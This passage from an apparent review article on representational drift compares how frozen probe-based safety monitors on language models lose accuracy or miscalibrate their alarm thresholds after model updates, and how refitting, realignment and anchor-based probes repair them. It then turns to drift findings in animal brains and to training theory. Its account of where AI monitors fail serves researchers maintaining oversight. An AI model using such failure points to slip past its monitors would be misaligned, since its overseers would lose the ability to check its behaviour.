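Large drops were also much more common for some monitors than for others. They occurred in 57.1 per cent of combinations for personal data, 35.9 per cent for harmful requests, 21.0 per cent for high-stakes situations and 7.9 per cent for refusal. The high figure for personal data is probably partly due to the choice of updates, since two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained to remove personal data from text. But training on refusals left the refusal probe fairly stable, so changing a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it. Duan also compared probes that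 read the user's request with probes that read the model's response in 12 combinations. The AUC fell by 0.030 for the request probes and 0.082 for the response probes.

Refitted probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC in the 42 combinations where Duan tried them. Duan then tested label-free realignment on 216 combinations, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or raise the AUC above 0.70. The two monitors that most often needed repair did much better than this. Realigned probes for personal data reached AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and those for harmful requests reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse.

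Before testing the updated model, Duan could also partly predict which probes would fail, using information such as the probe's original AUC and how far apart its two groups were. For a type of update absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages.

The 2,520 combinations are far from independent. The five probes at each layer came from overlapping samples, and merging barely changed the results, so the fine-tuning figures rest on eight distinct fine-tunes, four per model. QLoRA's higher rate of large drops is hard to interpret because Duan used it only with safety data, whereas the LoRA figures average over general, safety and privacy data. More importantly for a long run, Duan studied two small models after single updates, so the results don't show whether the damage accumulates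 over fifty updates or whether one map from the last checkpoint to the first would still repair it.

### Why some probes survive rotation

Tsatsos studied larger changes to a model and found far less damage. He started with four base models, trained only to predict text, with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each had two successors, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Tsatsos fitted a probe for harmful requests on each base model and applied it unchanged to the successors.

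The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Under distillation, 38 directions based on unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

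A probe's output changes only when representations move along its weights w, and the successors' representations moved partly in directions that don't affect it. If rotation by an angle θ were the only source of loss and both groups were round clouds of equal size, the old probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them. For the distilled models that gives 82 to 86 per cent, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, so the angle alone overestimates the loss.

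The contrast with Duan is fairly small on the benchmark they share, because Duan's refusal monitor also used XSTest and was the only one of Duan's monitors that rarely failed. Tsatsos also chose a good layer for each probe and averaged the vectors of the last eight tokens, while Duan used six fixed layers and a single token. These choices may explain some of the difference, although nobody has varied them in one experiment.

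At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes still wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones.

### When the alarm threshold fails

A frozen monitor consists of a probe and a threshold, and the threshold can fail even when the probe still separates the two groups well. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. They tested 16 public updates in 18 combinations of update and dataset, split into two phases of nine.

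In the first phase, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the largest failure, an update of Mistral-7B raised the rate from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. In the second phase, which covered new chat versions and later stages of chat training, the rate at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. There, the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, although the AUC barely moved. The experimenters also formatted the prompts differently in the two phases, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

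None of these 18 probes had failed by Duan's criteria. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006 at the layer Shire and Kim had selected for each probe, but it fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers. This supports the idea that Duan's choice of layers contributed to the larger drops.

A false-positive rate of 1 per cent depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, so a modest shift can change it a great deal. For instance, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a 1 per cent threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If the average rises by one standard deviation, about 9 per cent of harmless prompts exceed the threshold. The AUC stays the same if the scores of harmful prompts rise equally. Shire and Kim modelled each update as a change in the average μ and standard deviation σ of the harmless scores:

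new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

In the second phase, this simple model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 for 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. This overstates its accuracy because many of the rates hardly changed, but the model was also that close for 17 of the 22 that changed noticeably.

The easiest repair is to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model and use those scores to set a new threshold. In all nine first-phase cases, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But it doesn't restore lost detection. With the new threshold, the Mistral probe caught 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update.

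Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried both a ridge map and a rotation on the first-phase cases, the second-phase cases and nine fine-tunes of their own. The AUC held up in every case, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the rotation. The ridge map may miss because it shrinks variation it can't predict, which changes how many scores reach the threshold. The developer should therefore set a probe's threshold again after realigning it.

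The similarity measures didn't give adequate warning either. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

### Relative representations

Realignment needs a new map for every checkpoint. An alternative is to describe each input by its position relative to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use the angles between vectors:

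r(x) = [angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(a_k)],

where h(x) is the model's vector for the input and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. In the four-item example, the item at (2, 1) makes an angle of 53 degrees with the one at (2, −1) and 127 degrees with the one at (−2, 1). If all the items rotate together, these angles stay the same, so a probe fitted to them keeps working. The experimenter has to run the anchors through every new checkpoint but doesn't need to label them again.

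Bakker and Louizos joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. The number of angles depends only on the number of anchors, which was 300 or 600, so the same probe can be used on models of different widths and depths. They tested whether a probe fitted on one model worked on another. They used six models with 3 to 8 billion weights for trivia and safety, and a separate group of four for mathematics.

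On average, the transferred probes kept 85 to 99 per cent of the AUC above chance, depending on the task. In one task, which was to predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the answer to a mathematics problem would be correct, probes fitted and tested on the same model reached an AUC of 0.818 and transferred probes reached 0.780. Since chance is 0.5, the transferred probes kept 0.280 of 0.318, or 88 per cent. Probes fitted directly on the tested model's ordinary vectors reached 0.779.

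Some transfers failed completely. On the same mathematics task, probes fitted on other models reached only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe fitted on that model reached about 0.785, so the information was readable there but encoded differently.

Moving between separately trained models is a harder test than following one model through a run. Bakker and Louizos also fixed their probes on two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on refusals. They report that probes using angles across all layers lost less accuracy than standard ones. Angles don't change when the whole representation rotates or grows uniformly, but they do change when it stretches unevenly. Rotation explained only about half of the drift in Dingeto's experiments, so these probes, like any others, need to be compared with a refitted probe.

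### Changes nobody thought to probe for

Every probe needs a concept that somebody has chosen and labelled. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them:

z = f(W h + b), with h ≈ D z,

where h is the vector, f sets most of the entries of z to zero, and each column of D is one feature. A feature in an image network might respond to furry animals or red objects, for example, without anyone having labelled those in advance.

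Filus and colleagues used such dictionaries to follow image networks through a sequence of tasks. They trained a dictionary on the network's vectors for one task and froze it. After later tasks, they showed the network the original images again and recorded which of the commonly active features no longer activated. They then mapped the later vectors back onto the earlier ones and checked which features reappeared. For those that did not, they trained a classifier to predict each feature's old activity from the new vectors. These steps compare frozen, realigned and refitted probes for every common feature at once.

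As the network learned ten tasks of 20 image classes each, a growing number of features became inactive. More did so with ordinary training than with a method that made the network imitate its own earlier outputs. Mapping the vectors back restored many of the missing features under every method. In a shorter sequence of two tasks, almost no features were still missing after the mapping when the network was trained with the imitation method. These networks lost accuracy on old tasks, so the experiment concerns forgetting more than drift, but the same procedure works when performance is stable.

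A feature's silence is often an artefact of the old dictionary, which can fail when the representation rotates, just as a frozen probe can. The "decodable" category is also very broad, because Filus and colleagues included any feature whose activity the classifier could predict with any success at all. Some of these features may be almost unreadable. The features are also only approximations, since a dictionary had to explain little more than 60 per cent of the variation in the vectors to be accepted.

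The experimenter should first check that an old dictionary still rebuilds the new vectors well. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat version's predictive performance, almost the same as a dictionary trained on the chat version itself. But a dictionary from a small Gemma model rebuilt its chat version's vectors poorly. Features can also appear to change by chance. If 1 per cent of a dictionary's 16,000 features appear to change between two recordings of the same checkpoint, those 160 changes are not evidence of drift.

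A frozen dictionary also has no entry for a concept that the network learns later. Crosscoders address this by learning one dictionary from two checkpoints together:

z = f(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + b), with h₁ ≈ D₁z and h₂ ≈ D₂z.

Each feature has one vector for the earlier checkpoint, in D₁, and another for the later one, in D₂. If both vectors are long, the checkpoints share the feature. If the earlier vector is close to zero, the feature may be new. Tsatsos cites Minder and colleagues (2025), who used this method to look for concepts that chat training had added to a base model.

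A feature that seems new may have existed earlier. Crosscoder training favours using few features, so it may leave out a weak contribution from one checkpoint even though the concept is present there. To check, the experimenter can collect inputs that strongly activate the feature and similar inputs that don't, then fit an ordinary probe at the earlier checkpoint. If the probe separates the two groups on fresh examples, the concept isn't new, and the experimenter can add those examples to the probe set and follow the concept through the rest of the run.

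## Checking that the change is really drift

If similarity falls over time or a frozen probe starts to fail, the recorded vectors have changed, but drift is only one possible cause. The table lists five others, with a test for each.

| Rival explanation | Example | Test that can exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | Rounding differs between two recordings | Compare the change with the test-retest floor |
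| Fluctuation around a fixed average | Some training batches push the vectors one way and later batches push them back | Measure at many lags and see whether the distance keeps growing |
| Changed inputs or behaviour | An agent starts opening different files | Show every checkpoint the same recorded inputs |
| Forgetting | The network loses an old skill | Test performance at every checkpoint |
| Altered recording | A software update changes which layer the script saves | Record a frozen copy alongside the system |

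The floor, the frozen copy and the performance test are fairly easy to add to a run. Fluctuations and changes in behaviour are harder to exclude, and both have complicated the study of drift in animal brains.

### How distance grows with lag

Suppose a representation moves a squared distance of 0.04 between consecutive checkpoints, and the test-retest floor is 0.02 in the same units. The squared distance at longer lags depends on how the steps combine.

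In a random walk, each step has a random direction that doesn't depend on the earlier ones. The steps partly cancel, and on average their squared lengths add up. If every step goes in the same direction, the lengths themselves add up, so two steps cover twice the distance and four times the squared distance. Measurement noise is unrelated to the movement and adds the same 0.02 at every lag. For a lag of ℓ checkpoints, the average squared distance is therefore

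random walk: d² = 0.02 + 0.04 ℓ,

steady movement in one direction: d² = 0.02 + 0.04 ℓ².

A representation that fluctuates around a fixed average behaves differently. At short lags it is still close to where it was, but at long lags its earlier position no longer matters and the distance stops growing:

fluctuation: d² = 0.02 + 0.065 × (1 − r(ℓ)),

where r(ℓ) is the correlation between the deviations from the average at two checkpoints ℓ apart. In this example, r is 0.38 at lag 1, 0.08 at lag 2 and zero at lag 4.

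| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Steady movement | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Fluctuation around an average | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.085 |

The random walk, steady movement and the fluctuation all give the same squared distance at lag 1, so an experimenter who measures only one interval can't tell them apart. But once the floor is subtracted, the squared distance doubles from lag 2 to lag 4 for the random walk, quadruples for steady movement, and hardly changes for the fluctuation.

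Real curves often combine a fluctuation with a random walk, so they rise steeply at first and then settle into a gentler, constant slope. That later slope is a better estimate of drift than the distance at lag 1, which includes the fluctuation. A plateau can come from either process, because a random walk also levels off once the representation has moved about as far as it can. The height of the plateau helps tell them apart, since a random walk levels off near the distance found after shuffling the inputs, while a small fluctuation levels off well below it.

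The distances have to come from unaligned vectors, because alignment can remove the difference experimenters want to detect. Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues (2022) showed this with a simulation in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*. They built a series of seven recurrent networks with increasingly different connections but the same output. The similarity of single units fell steadily along the series. After alignment, however, the networks looked as similar as versions of one network whose weights only fluctuated around a single solution.

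### Apparent drift in animals

Jensen and colleagues then recorded from six rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Three rats had electrodes in the motor cortex and three in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region that helps to control the learned movement. The recordings ran continuously, so the experimenters could follow some neurons for weeks. For each neuron, they correlated its average firing pattern during the movement on one day with its pattern on another, and fitted a curve of the form

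similarity = β e^(−lag/τ).

The time constant τ is the number of days the similarity takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value, so a larger τ means a more stable neuron.

The estimate of τ rose with recording length, from about 20 days for neurons with short recordings to about 100 days for neurons with long ones. To check whether the neurons they could follow for longest were simply more stable, they took neurons with at least two weeks of data and used only part of each recording. The shorter recordings again gave lower estimates. They attribute this to hunger, arousal and hormone levels, which vary over hours or days but stay within limits. A short recording captures the resulting rise in distance but not the plateau. When they extrapolated to very long recordings, τ was about 103 days in the striatum and 75 days in the motor cortex.

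Some drift remained, and much of it coincided with changes in how the rats moved. The task fixed the time between the two presses but not the path of the paws, which changed slowly over the weeks while performance stayed the same. Neural activity tended to differ more between days when the movement also differed more, with an average correlation of 0.30 in the striatum and 0.25 in the motor cortex.

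These correlations are close to what Jensen and colleagues found would be expected if behaviour were the only cause, even though they look too small to explain much. They fitted a model that predicted each neuron's activity from the rat's movements on a single day, then used it to generate activity for every other day, so that the link between movement and activity never changed. The correlations in this artificial data were 0.38 and 0.22. The same comparison for an innate movement, the way a rat shakes itself dry, is less informative because the expected correlations are so small. The measured correlations were 0.12 in the striatum and 0.01 in the motor cortex, and the second was indistinguishable from zero.

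The result supports a stable link between neurons and movement, but it does not show where the change began. Motor areas help produce behaviour, so a change in their activity could have altered the movement. Jensen and colleagues point out that if the surroundings stay the same, lasting changes in behaviour must ultimately come from changes in neural activity. An analysis that removes everything correlated with behaviour may therefore also remove real drift.

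A similar case comes from the hippocampus, where drift is often large. In *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022) imaged the hippocampus while bats repeated very similar flights in a familiar space. Most neurons kept their place preferences for days and weeks, and differences between flights explained most of the apparent changes. An experimenter who recorded only the start and end of each flight could have mistaken the effect of a slightly different route for a change in the representation.

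Behaviour can also change what an animal sees. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, 14 adults looked freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. Their gaze patterns for the same picture differed more when more sessions separated the two viewings. The experimenters then dimmed the parts of each picture that a person had looked at the least and passed the result through CORnet-S, an image network with fixed weights. In all four of the network's main stages, its responses to the two viewings also became less similar as the number of sessions between them grew. This trend disappeared when the experimenters shuffled the points of gaze across sessions.

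The network's weights never changed, so it can't have drifted in the strict sense, and changes in its input alone produced the trend. But the trend was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between activity patterns rose by about 0.005 for each extra session, and the time between sessions explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in gaze. The experiment therefore shows that shifts of gaze can produce apparent drift, but not that they can produce as much as is found in brain recordings.

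Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose another source within the brain that doesn't involve changes in the connections between neurons. They simulated 2,592 neurons that inhibit one another and kept every connection fixed. Only each neuron's threshold, the level of input at which it fires, varied from day to day. When a neuron's threshold rises, it fires less and inhibits its neighbours less. The neighbours then respond more to the stimuli that neuron prefers, so their preferences shift towards its own. In the simulation, some neurons fell silent and others became active again, much as in the recordings of mouse parietal cortex.

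A decoder fitted on one simulated day did badly on later days, although the network's fixed output connections could still reconstruct the input. A decoder fitted on data from many days recovered much of the lost accuracy, because the fit required a combination of neurons that worked under all the different thresholds. A frozen probe can therefore fail even when another fixed readout would have worked throughout.

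Haimerl and Machens suggest a way to tell the two mechanisms apart. In their model, a neuron's connections limit how far its preferred orientation can move, and the changes form a bell-shaped distribution around zero. When they added noise to the learning of the connections in a small network, preferences could eventually move by any amount. The two simulations differ in size and inputs, so the contrast depends more on the theory than on a matched comparison. Van der Veldt and colleagues define drift as change that comes from altered weights and doesn't return to an average. By that definition, thresholds that fluctuate within limits wouldn't count as drift, even if a decoder trained on one day performs poorly on other days.

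### Drift in visual cortex after the controls

The debate over behaviour has been most active for the visual cortex. Sadeh and Clopath (2022) argue in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* that gradual changes in attention, arousal or running can alter responses and so contribute to measured drift. Several studies have tried to measure how much drift remains after controlling for such changes.

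Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, built a control into what the animals saw. Once a week for five to seven weeks, they showed mice striped patterns, called gratings, and a 30-second film clip. About a fifth of the neurons responded reliably to both. For each neuron they calculated

drift index = (w − b) / (w + b),

where w is the correlation between its responses on different trials within a session and b is the correlation between its responses in different sessions. If w is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the index is 0.2. The index compares each neuron with its own reliability within a session, much as a test-retest floor does.

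On average, the same neurons responded much more stably to the gratings than to the film. The gap grew over the weeks in six of the twelve mice, was there from the start in three, and was small or not significant in the other three. Mismatched cells or damaged tissue should have affected both kinds of response, so neither easily explains the difference. In further groups of three or four mice, the difference remained with gentler surgery, with gratings and film clips of matched timing, and when the mice saw neither stimulus for six weeks between two recordings.

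The gratings are a poor control for gaze because a repeating pattern, unlike a film, looks much the same wherever the animal looks. Marks and Goard tracked the pupils of four mice and found no clear relation between drift and either eye movements or pupil size. In the pooled data, though, eye movements seemed to decrease slightly more during the film. According to the perceptual-sampling study, average pupil position per session, the kind of summary Marks and Goard used, can also miss changes in which parts of a scene an animal looks at. Marks and Goard's mice had no task either, so the condition that performance stays stable can't be checked.

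In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) studied the stripe angle that each neuron prefers, which running and arousal hardly affect. They estimated how much changes in running and arousal between sessions could have influenced each neuron. Leaving out the most affected half of the measurements barely changed the overall drift.

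Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, provide the best evidence on lag. They imaged visual cortex and three other areas in six mice that walked round a figure-8 maze in 13 or 14 sessions over 47 days. The correlation between population responses fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for the most distant ones. An exponential decline towards zero fitted well, and allowing for a plateau did not improve the fit. A random walk within a limited range should produce this pattern, which is evidence against a small fluctuation around a fixed average.

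Peters and colleagues also recorded position, speed, acceleration and the forces that the mice applied to the apparatus. When they removed the neural change that these measurements could explain, the time constant rose only from 9.5 to 11.4 sessions (about 33 to 40 days). Neural drift was also similar throughout the maze, while behaviour changed much more in some places than in others.

The measurements don't include gaze or whisker movements, so some behavioural causes remain possible. The experimenters also moved the reward from the left of the maze to the right after the tenth session. Every pair of sessions ten or more apart therefore spans this move, which may have contributed to the low similarity at the longest lags.

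A large change between two recordings is weaker evidence of drift than a moderate change across many recordings. In *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features*, Wang, de Laittre and colleagues (2026) fitted decoders that identified film features from activity in mouse visual cortex with about 99 per cent accuracy. Ninety minutes later, accuracy had fallen to 56 per cent for scenery and 47 per cent for local motion. Refitting the decoders recovered only part of the loss, so a simple rotation of the representation can't explain it. But the recordings cover only one interval, and a temporary change of state could have caused the same loss.

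Lasting change in visual cortex is well supported, particularly by Peters and colleagues, but a single time constant understates the uncertainty about its speed. Unmeasured behaviour could account for some of the apparent speed, and short recordings exaggerate it.

### Gradual movement and sudden jumps

Between two checkpoints, genuine drift may change every unit a little, or change a few units a lot while the rest stay the same. The growth of squared distance can't distinguish these cases, because independent jumps in single units also make it grow in proportion to the lag until much of the population has changed.

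Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, examined whether neurons jump or move gradually, using Driscoll and colleagues' parietal recordings and Marks and Goard's recordings of neural responses to a film. They took pairs of neurons with correlated activity in the later of two sessions and measured how much of that correlation was new. If neurons jump, some pairs go from unrelated to strongly correlated between one session and the next. If all neurons move gradually, changes that large take several sessions.

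Both datasets contained a mixture of small steps and sudden changes, so neither matched a Gaussian random walk, in which every neuron takes small steps drawn from a bell curve. Sudden changes made up an estimated 73.6 per cent of the total in parietal cortex and 57.8 per cent in visual cortex, with standard errors of about 8 percentage points. The difference between the two areas may be due to chance (p = 0.127), and the datasets also differed in the animals' tasks and the gaps between sessions. A wrongly matched cell would also look like a sudden change, so these estimates depend on accurate matching.

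Jumps can make drift easier to correct. An adaptive readout is a decoder that updates itself as the representation moves, without new labels. The version that Micou and O'Leary simulated starts with a good estimate of the stimulus each neuron prefers. With sudden drift, each daily update has four steps:

1. Use the old estimates to predict how strongly each pair of neurons should be correlated.
2. Compare the predictions with the day's activity and flag the neurons that no longer fit.
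3. Keep the old estimates for all the other neurons.
4. Work out the new preference of each flagged neuron from its correlations with the neurons that stayed put.

Suppose 5 neurons out of 100 each shift their preferred direction by 60 degrees, and noise makes each estimate uncertain by about 5 degrees. The five are easy to spot, and the other 95 provide fixed reference points for re-estimating their preferred directions. If instead all 100 shift by 3 degrees, the average shift is the same, but no neuron's shift stands out from the noise and no neuron is fixed to serve as a reference. In the simulations, the readout always performed better with sudden drift than with gradual drift at the same drift rate and population size. Its errors still accumulated over time, though it stayed accurate for longer with larger populations.

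This readout is a best case, and Micou and O'Leary don't claim that the brain works this way. It also relies on an assumption about what kind of drift to expect. Realigning an artificial network is usually simpler, because recordings of its responses to the same inputs at two checkpoints show directly which units have moved. An adaptive readout could be useful when the old inputs are no longer available. Micou and O'Leary also suggest that concentrating the weight changes from training on fewer connections could make the resulting drift easier to correct, but they haven't tested this.

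### A checklist for artificial systems

The experimenter can reload an artificial network's old weights, repeat an input exactly and record every unit. This allows more decisive checks than neuroscientists can usually make.

1. Look first at the frozen copy or, for a conversation, the model with an empty context. If its vectors have moved by more than the test-retest floor, repair the recording before interpreting anything else.

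2. Combine old and new weights with old and new inputs. The old weights on recent inputs show how far changed inputs alone can move the representation, as in the experiment on gaze. The new weights on the original inputs show the effect of the changed weights. An agent's inputs include tool results and the files it chose to open, so the experimenter has to save those too.

3. Decide before the run how much performance may vary, and require the whole confidence interval to stay within that margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the test has 1,000 items. If 30 answers go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the average change is zero, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±1.5 points, which is narrow enough. With 100 items and three changes in each direction, the interval is about ±4.8 points, so the test can't establish that performance was stable.

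4. Log behaviour that the score ignores, such as the length of answers, the choice of tools and the order of actions. Check whether the representation changes most when these do. If it does so even on the fixed probe set, changed inputs can't be the reason, and the same weight changes may have altered both. In that case, subtracting the behavioural part would hide real drift.

5. Plot squared distance against lag, with the floor subtracted, and keep recording for several times as long as the slowest known cycle. If the training data repeats every ten checkpoints, a run of 12 is too short. A dip in the curve at lag 10 would suggest that the representation is following the data and returning.

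6. Put the old biases and rescaling factors back into the new network while keeping its other weights. A bias is a constant added to a unit's input, so it acts much like a neuron's threshold. If the old responses largely return, changes in how readily units respond explain most of the movement. If they don't, the test is inconclusive, because the new weights may work properly only with the new biases.

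7. Fit one probe on several checkpoints together and test it on later ones that it has not seen. If it works where a probe from a single checkpoint fails, the concept has stayed readable in a fixed direction and the first probe relied on features that were less stable.

8. Plot how much each unit has changed, as well as the average. If a few units account for most of the movement, compare them with the log of resets and look at extra checkpoints around the time of the jump. Changes during a conversation can be abrupt too, so an experimenter may need to measure every turn around a change of subject.

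## Why representations drift while the weights keep changing

Once the checks have ruled out noise, changed inputs and forgetting, changes in the weights are the likely cause of drift. The weights can keep changing without making the network perform worse because many different settings of the weights solve the same task equally well. Researchers disagree about what moves the network from one setting to another.

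### Equal solutions in a network with two weights

The smallest example has one input x, one middle unit and one output. The middle unit's activity is w₁x, and the output is w₁w₂x. If the correct output is x, the product w₁w₂ has to be 1. Setting (w₁, w₂) to (1, 1) or (2, 0.5) achieves this, but the middle unit's activity is twice as large with the second setting. All the settings with a product of 1 lie on a curve, and the network could drift along it without making an error.

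Training corrects movement off the curve w₁w₂ = 1 but not movement along it. Suppose the network learns by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, here L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². If random noise moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), the output becomes 10 per cent too high. Small gradient steps then bring the weights back to the curve at about (1.054, 0.949). The output is right again, but the middle unit is about 5 per cent more active than before. The loss is the same everywhere on the curve, so training doesn't return the weights to (1, 1), and the effects of later noise can accumulate.

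The solutions do differ in how much noise in the weights raises the loss. The matrix of the loss's second derivatives describes how sharply the loss rises around a solution, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal) is w₁² + w₂² anywhere on the curve. The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). The loss is therefore flatter around (1, 1), where a small random change to both weights raises it less than half as much on average.

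Some kinds of noise push the network towards the flatter part. One is label noise, meaning random errors in the target outputs. For an input of 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by

1 − η²e²,

where η is the learning rate and e is the error on that step. Errors in either direction shrink the imbalance, so the weights move towards (1, 1). Because η is squared, they do so very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and targets that are wrong by 1, up or down at random, the imbalance halves in about 6,900 steps. Without label noise, an error in the output near (2, 0.5) halves in about 16. Noise added directly to the weights also pushes the network along the curve in either direction, so it wanders more.

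### Noise in the weights

In a larger network, one layer can rotate the whole representation while the next layer undoes the rotation. *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models* (Qin, Farashahi and colleagues, 2023) studies a network whose representation can also rotate. It learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, and an anti-Hebbian rule, which makes output units that are active together inhibit each other more. Together, these rules adjust the connections to make each pair of outputs as similar as the corresponding pair of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together leaves those similarities unchanged, so every rotation of a solution is equally good.

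When they added random noise to each weight update, the outputs moved like a rigid cloud of points turning at random. The network kept doing its job, and the similarities between items stayed the same. The speed of rotation was approximately

¼ ησ² × (1/λ₁² + 1/λ₂² + …),

where σ² is the strength of the noise and each λ is the variance of the inputs along one of the directions that the network represents. Weak directions dominate this sum. In one simulation the variances were 4.5, 3.5 and 1, and the weakest direction contributed nearly nine-tenths of the total.

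Qin and colleagues also studied a version whose units each respond to a limited range of positions, as many neurons in the hippocampus do. The preferred positions wandered, and units fell silent and became active again while the share of active units stayed constant. Strongly tuned units drifted more slowly. The preferred positions also stayed more evenly spread than if each had wandered independently. This coordination is a testable prediction. The preserved similarities also appeared in the hippocampus and parietal cortex recordings they analysed.

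### A slow move towards flatter solutions

The number of active units in the corridor network of Ratzon and colleagues kept falling for a long time after its performance had settled. A random walk among equally good solutions should instead have left the overall statistics of the activity unchanged. Ratzon and colleagues explain the decline by the same pull towards flatness as in the two-weight network. A silent unit contributes nothing to the output, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Unlike the inactive units in the long robot runs, these silent units did no harm, because the remaining units became more informative about position.

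The kind of noise determines the kind of flatness the network moves towards. Theory predicts that label noise reduces the sum of the curvatures in different directions, while noise in the weight updates reduces the sum of their logarithms. If two curvatures are 10 and 0.1, halving the larger one lowers the sum by 5 but the sum of the natural logarithms by only 0.7. Reducing the smaller one to 0.01 lowers the sum by only 0.09 but the sum of the logarithms by 2.3. Update noise therefore tends to push small curvatures to zero, which can happen when the network silences whole units. In the simulations, the share of active units fell much less with label noise than with update noise, although the units responded to fewer inputs.

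Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with various tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise. In all but a negligible number, fast learning was followed by a much slower movement in one direction. With the learning rules Adam and RMSprop, units fell silent even without added noise, possibly because these rules rescale each update in a way that acts like noise. Ratzon and colleagues also reran Qin and colleagues' published code and found a long period of silencing before the steady state described in the original paper.

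The same trend appeared in four sets of recordings from the hippocampus, chosen because the animals had had little time to get used to their surroundings. Over periods from 200 minutes to 11 days, the number of cells representing the animal's position fell, and the remaining cells carried more information about it. This matches the prediction, but other mechanisms could also make a code sparser with experience. The link between flatness and silent units also applies only to networks with one hidden layer. In other designs, a move towards flatter solutions may show up in a different statistic.

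### Inputs that the network has learned to ignore

In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Farhad Pashakhanloo shows that ordinary training examples can cause drift, even without added noise, if they contain material that the task doesn't need. One network in the paper compresses n input numbers to m outputs, keeping the m directions in which the inputs vary most and suppressing the rest.

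After training, an input that lies entirely in the kept directions does not change the weights, because the network already represents it correctly. An input entirely in the suppressed directions does not change them either, because the output is zero. But an input with components in both produces an update proportional to the product of the two components. This update pushes the weights off the set of solutions, and later updates bring them back to a slightly different solution.

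When each kept direction has a variance of 1 and each suppressed one a small variance λ, the drift rate is approximately

(η³λ²/8) × (m − 1)(n − m).

Drift caused by irrelevant inputs is proportional to (m − 1)(n − m), where m is the number of outputs and n the number of inputs. With 30 outputs, going from 50 inputs to 80 makes drift two and a half times as fast. Adding outputs first increases drift and then reduces it. With 20 inputs, the product is 90 for 10 outputs but zero for 20, because the network then keeps all of its input and ignores nothing. Simulations on images of handwritten digits showed the same rise and fall. Doubling the variance of the irrelevant inputs quadruples the drift. Noise added directly to the weights produces drift proportional to m − 1, so that drift increases steadily with the number of outputs.

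The exact formulas apply to linear networks with small learning rates. More irrelevant noise also made the representation change faster in a simulated non-linear network. Pashakhanloo found no animal study that had tested this effect, and he suggests experiments with smells, where the experimenter can control the number and strength of the distractors.

### Random change held in check by learning

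Learning causes the drift in Pashakhanloo's model, but in the brain it may restrain drift. Eppler, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning*, analysed long-term recordings from the auditory cortex of mice that heard familiar sounds. For each pair of neurons they calculated a signal correlation, which measures how similarly the two respond to different sounds, and a noise correlation, which measures whether their activity rises and falls together when the sound is the same. Noise correlations indirectly indicate how strongly two neurons are connected.

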